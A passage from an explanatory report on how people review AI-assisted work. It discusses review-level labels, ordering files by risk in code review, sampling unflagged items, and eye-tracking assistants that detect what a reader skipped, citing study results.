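The same information could help whoever receives the work next. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) suggests labelling each piece of text by how far it has been checked. The levels run from no review, through automated checks only, to partial or full human review, and then to structured validation, such as an expert checking each claim independently. A label like "automated review only" on the landlord's answer might stop a reader from assuming that polished writing was carefully checked. But the levels describe how much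 text a person reviewed and by what method, and a full review can still miss the thirty-day error.

### Putting the riskiest items first

If reviewers pay less attention to whatever comes last, a tool could put the items most likely to contain errors first. The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues gives some idea of how much this could help. The code reviewed in it had two defects, a discount rule that left out customers at one membership level and a missing command that made the program overcharge for shipping to the UK.

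| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping charge | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the shipping charge could be due to chance. More than 70% of participants thought the position of the defects hadn't affected whether they found them.

Suppose a tool could put the file with the discount defect either first or last. If it chose the order at random, reviewers would find the defect about 48% of the time. If it put the file first in 80% of cases, they would find it about 56% of the time. This improvement is worth having because it takes no extra effort from the reviewer, but it depends on the tool ranking the files correctly, and a wrong ranking would be worse than a random one.

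Moving one file up in the review order moves another down. Reviewers in the experiment found an average of 1.04 defects each when the discount rule came first, compared with 0.88 when the shipping charge did. Both files contained a defect, so a ranking based only on the chance of an error would rank them equally. A better order would start with the errors people tend to miss when they come late, but nobody has a good way to predict which errors those are.

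In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and Kalina (2023) used past reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used programming tool, to compare ways of ordering files. They found that a simple ranking of files by their changes was better than alphabetical order at placing the files that needed more reviewing effort. They didn't measure whether reviewers would have caught more errors. A ranking by size would also be a poor guide to silent defects like the removed permission check, which is one line among 400.

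Data from ordinary projects suggest that a file's position in a review matters slightly. Rahman and colleagues found that the share of files involved in a later bug fix rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. Some of this rise may be unrelated to attention, since only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth position, and large pull requests had higher bug rates anyway. The rates are probably so high because the measure is loose, counting a file whenever the next change to it looks like a bug fix.

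An interface that orders material by risk can also let reviewers skip whatever isn't flagged. In *GAZE* (2025), a tool for reviewing video, software flags moments that may show private information or other problems, and reviewers go through the flags in order of priority instead of watching the whole recording. The tool also sends a random sample of accepted items to a second reviewer who can't see the first decision. A similar tool for agent logs would also need to sample unflagged steps, as METR's investigators did, to find problems the software missed.

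### Sensing what a reader skipped

An interface with an eye tracker could, in principle, detect that a reviewer has skipped a paragraph and direct them back to it. Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) built a similar assistant, described in *From Gaze to Guidance*. The reader wears smart glasses that record the scene and estimate where the eyes are pointing. Every half second, GPT-4.1 receives a picture with a red dot where the reader is estimated to be looking and names the word under it. After the person finishes reading, the model compares these words with the passage and lists what the reader dwelt on, reread or skipped. A voice assistant uses the list to offer help.

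The half-second interval limits what the system can detect. At the reading speed estimated earlier, a 12-word sentence takes nearly four seconds, so the system has seven or eight chances to record a word from it and should usually detect when someone skips the whole sentence. But it records only about two-thirds of the words even when a reader looks at every one, so it can't detect whether someone skipped a "not" or the number of days in a notice period.

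The researchers tested the assistant in a reading comprehension task, not an error-finding task. Thirty-six people read short passages about inflation and plate tectonics and talked to an assistant after each one. The assistant had the gaze analysis for one passage and, for the other, an analysis of what readers in general would probably find difficult.

| Test | With gaze | Without gaze |
|---|---|---|
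| Recalling facts from the passage | 96.3% | 88.9% |
| Defining a term | 83.3% | 77.8% |
| Applying the ideas | 51.9% | 49.1% |

Only the difference in recall was statistically significant. Each passage had three recall questions, so the gain is about one extra correct answer for every four or five people. The result shows that gaze can help an assistant choose what to talk about, but a reader can remember what a passage says, for example that the notice period is thirty days, without noticing that it is wrong.

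The assistant also misinterpreted how people read. One participant skimmed some parts because they already knew the topic, and the assistant treated this as a need for help. Another said it had treated passages they reread as difficult, although those were the ones they understood best. This fits the earlier finding that gaze is a weak sign of careful checking. In a review, such a system might keep sending an expert back to boilerplate they had sensibly skipped, and the expert would soon ignore its prompts. The researchers first tried interrupting people while they read, but dropped the idea after pilot sessions because it disrupted and frustrated readers even when the assistant was right.

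Programmers have similar tools. *GAZEAIDE* (2026) can fade blocks of code that a programmer has already viewed and restore them when the programmer looks back. It can also turn the viewed regions into a list of review steps with notes. The paper presents these features as examples of what researchers could study and doesn't claim that they improve review. Fading is risky because it makes code less prominent once someone has looked at it, whether or not they understood it. A reviewer who glanced at a permission check without recognising its importance would find it harder to notice the second time. *GazeCopilot* (2025) instead adds live gaze data to a coding assistant's prompts so that the assistant can rewrite code that seems hard to read.

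Even a perfect gaze-sensing tool would fix only part of the problem. In the invented example at the start, getting reviewers to open every step helped much more than making sure they looked at every error in the steps they opened, and it doesn't require an eye tracker. Gaze sensing could be more useful for a long written answer, where all the text is already open and a scroll record can't show whether someone read it or skimmed it. Researchers could test this by planting false statements throughout a long AI answer, showing half the reviewers which passages they had skipped, and comparing the two groups' catch rates and false alarm rates.
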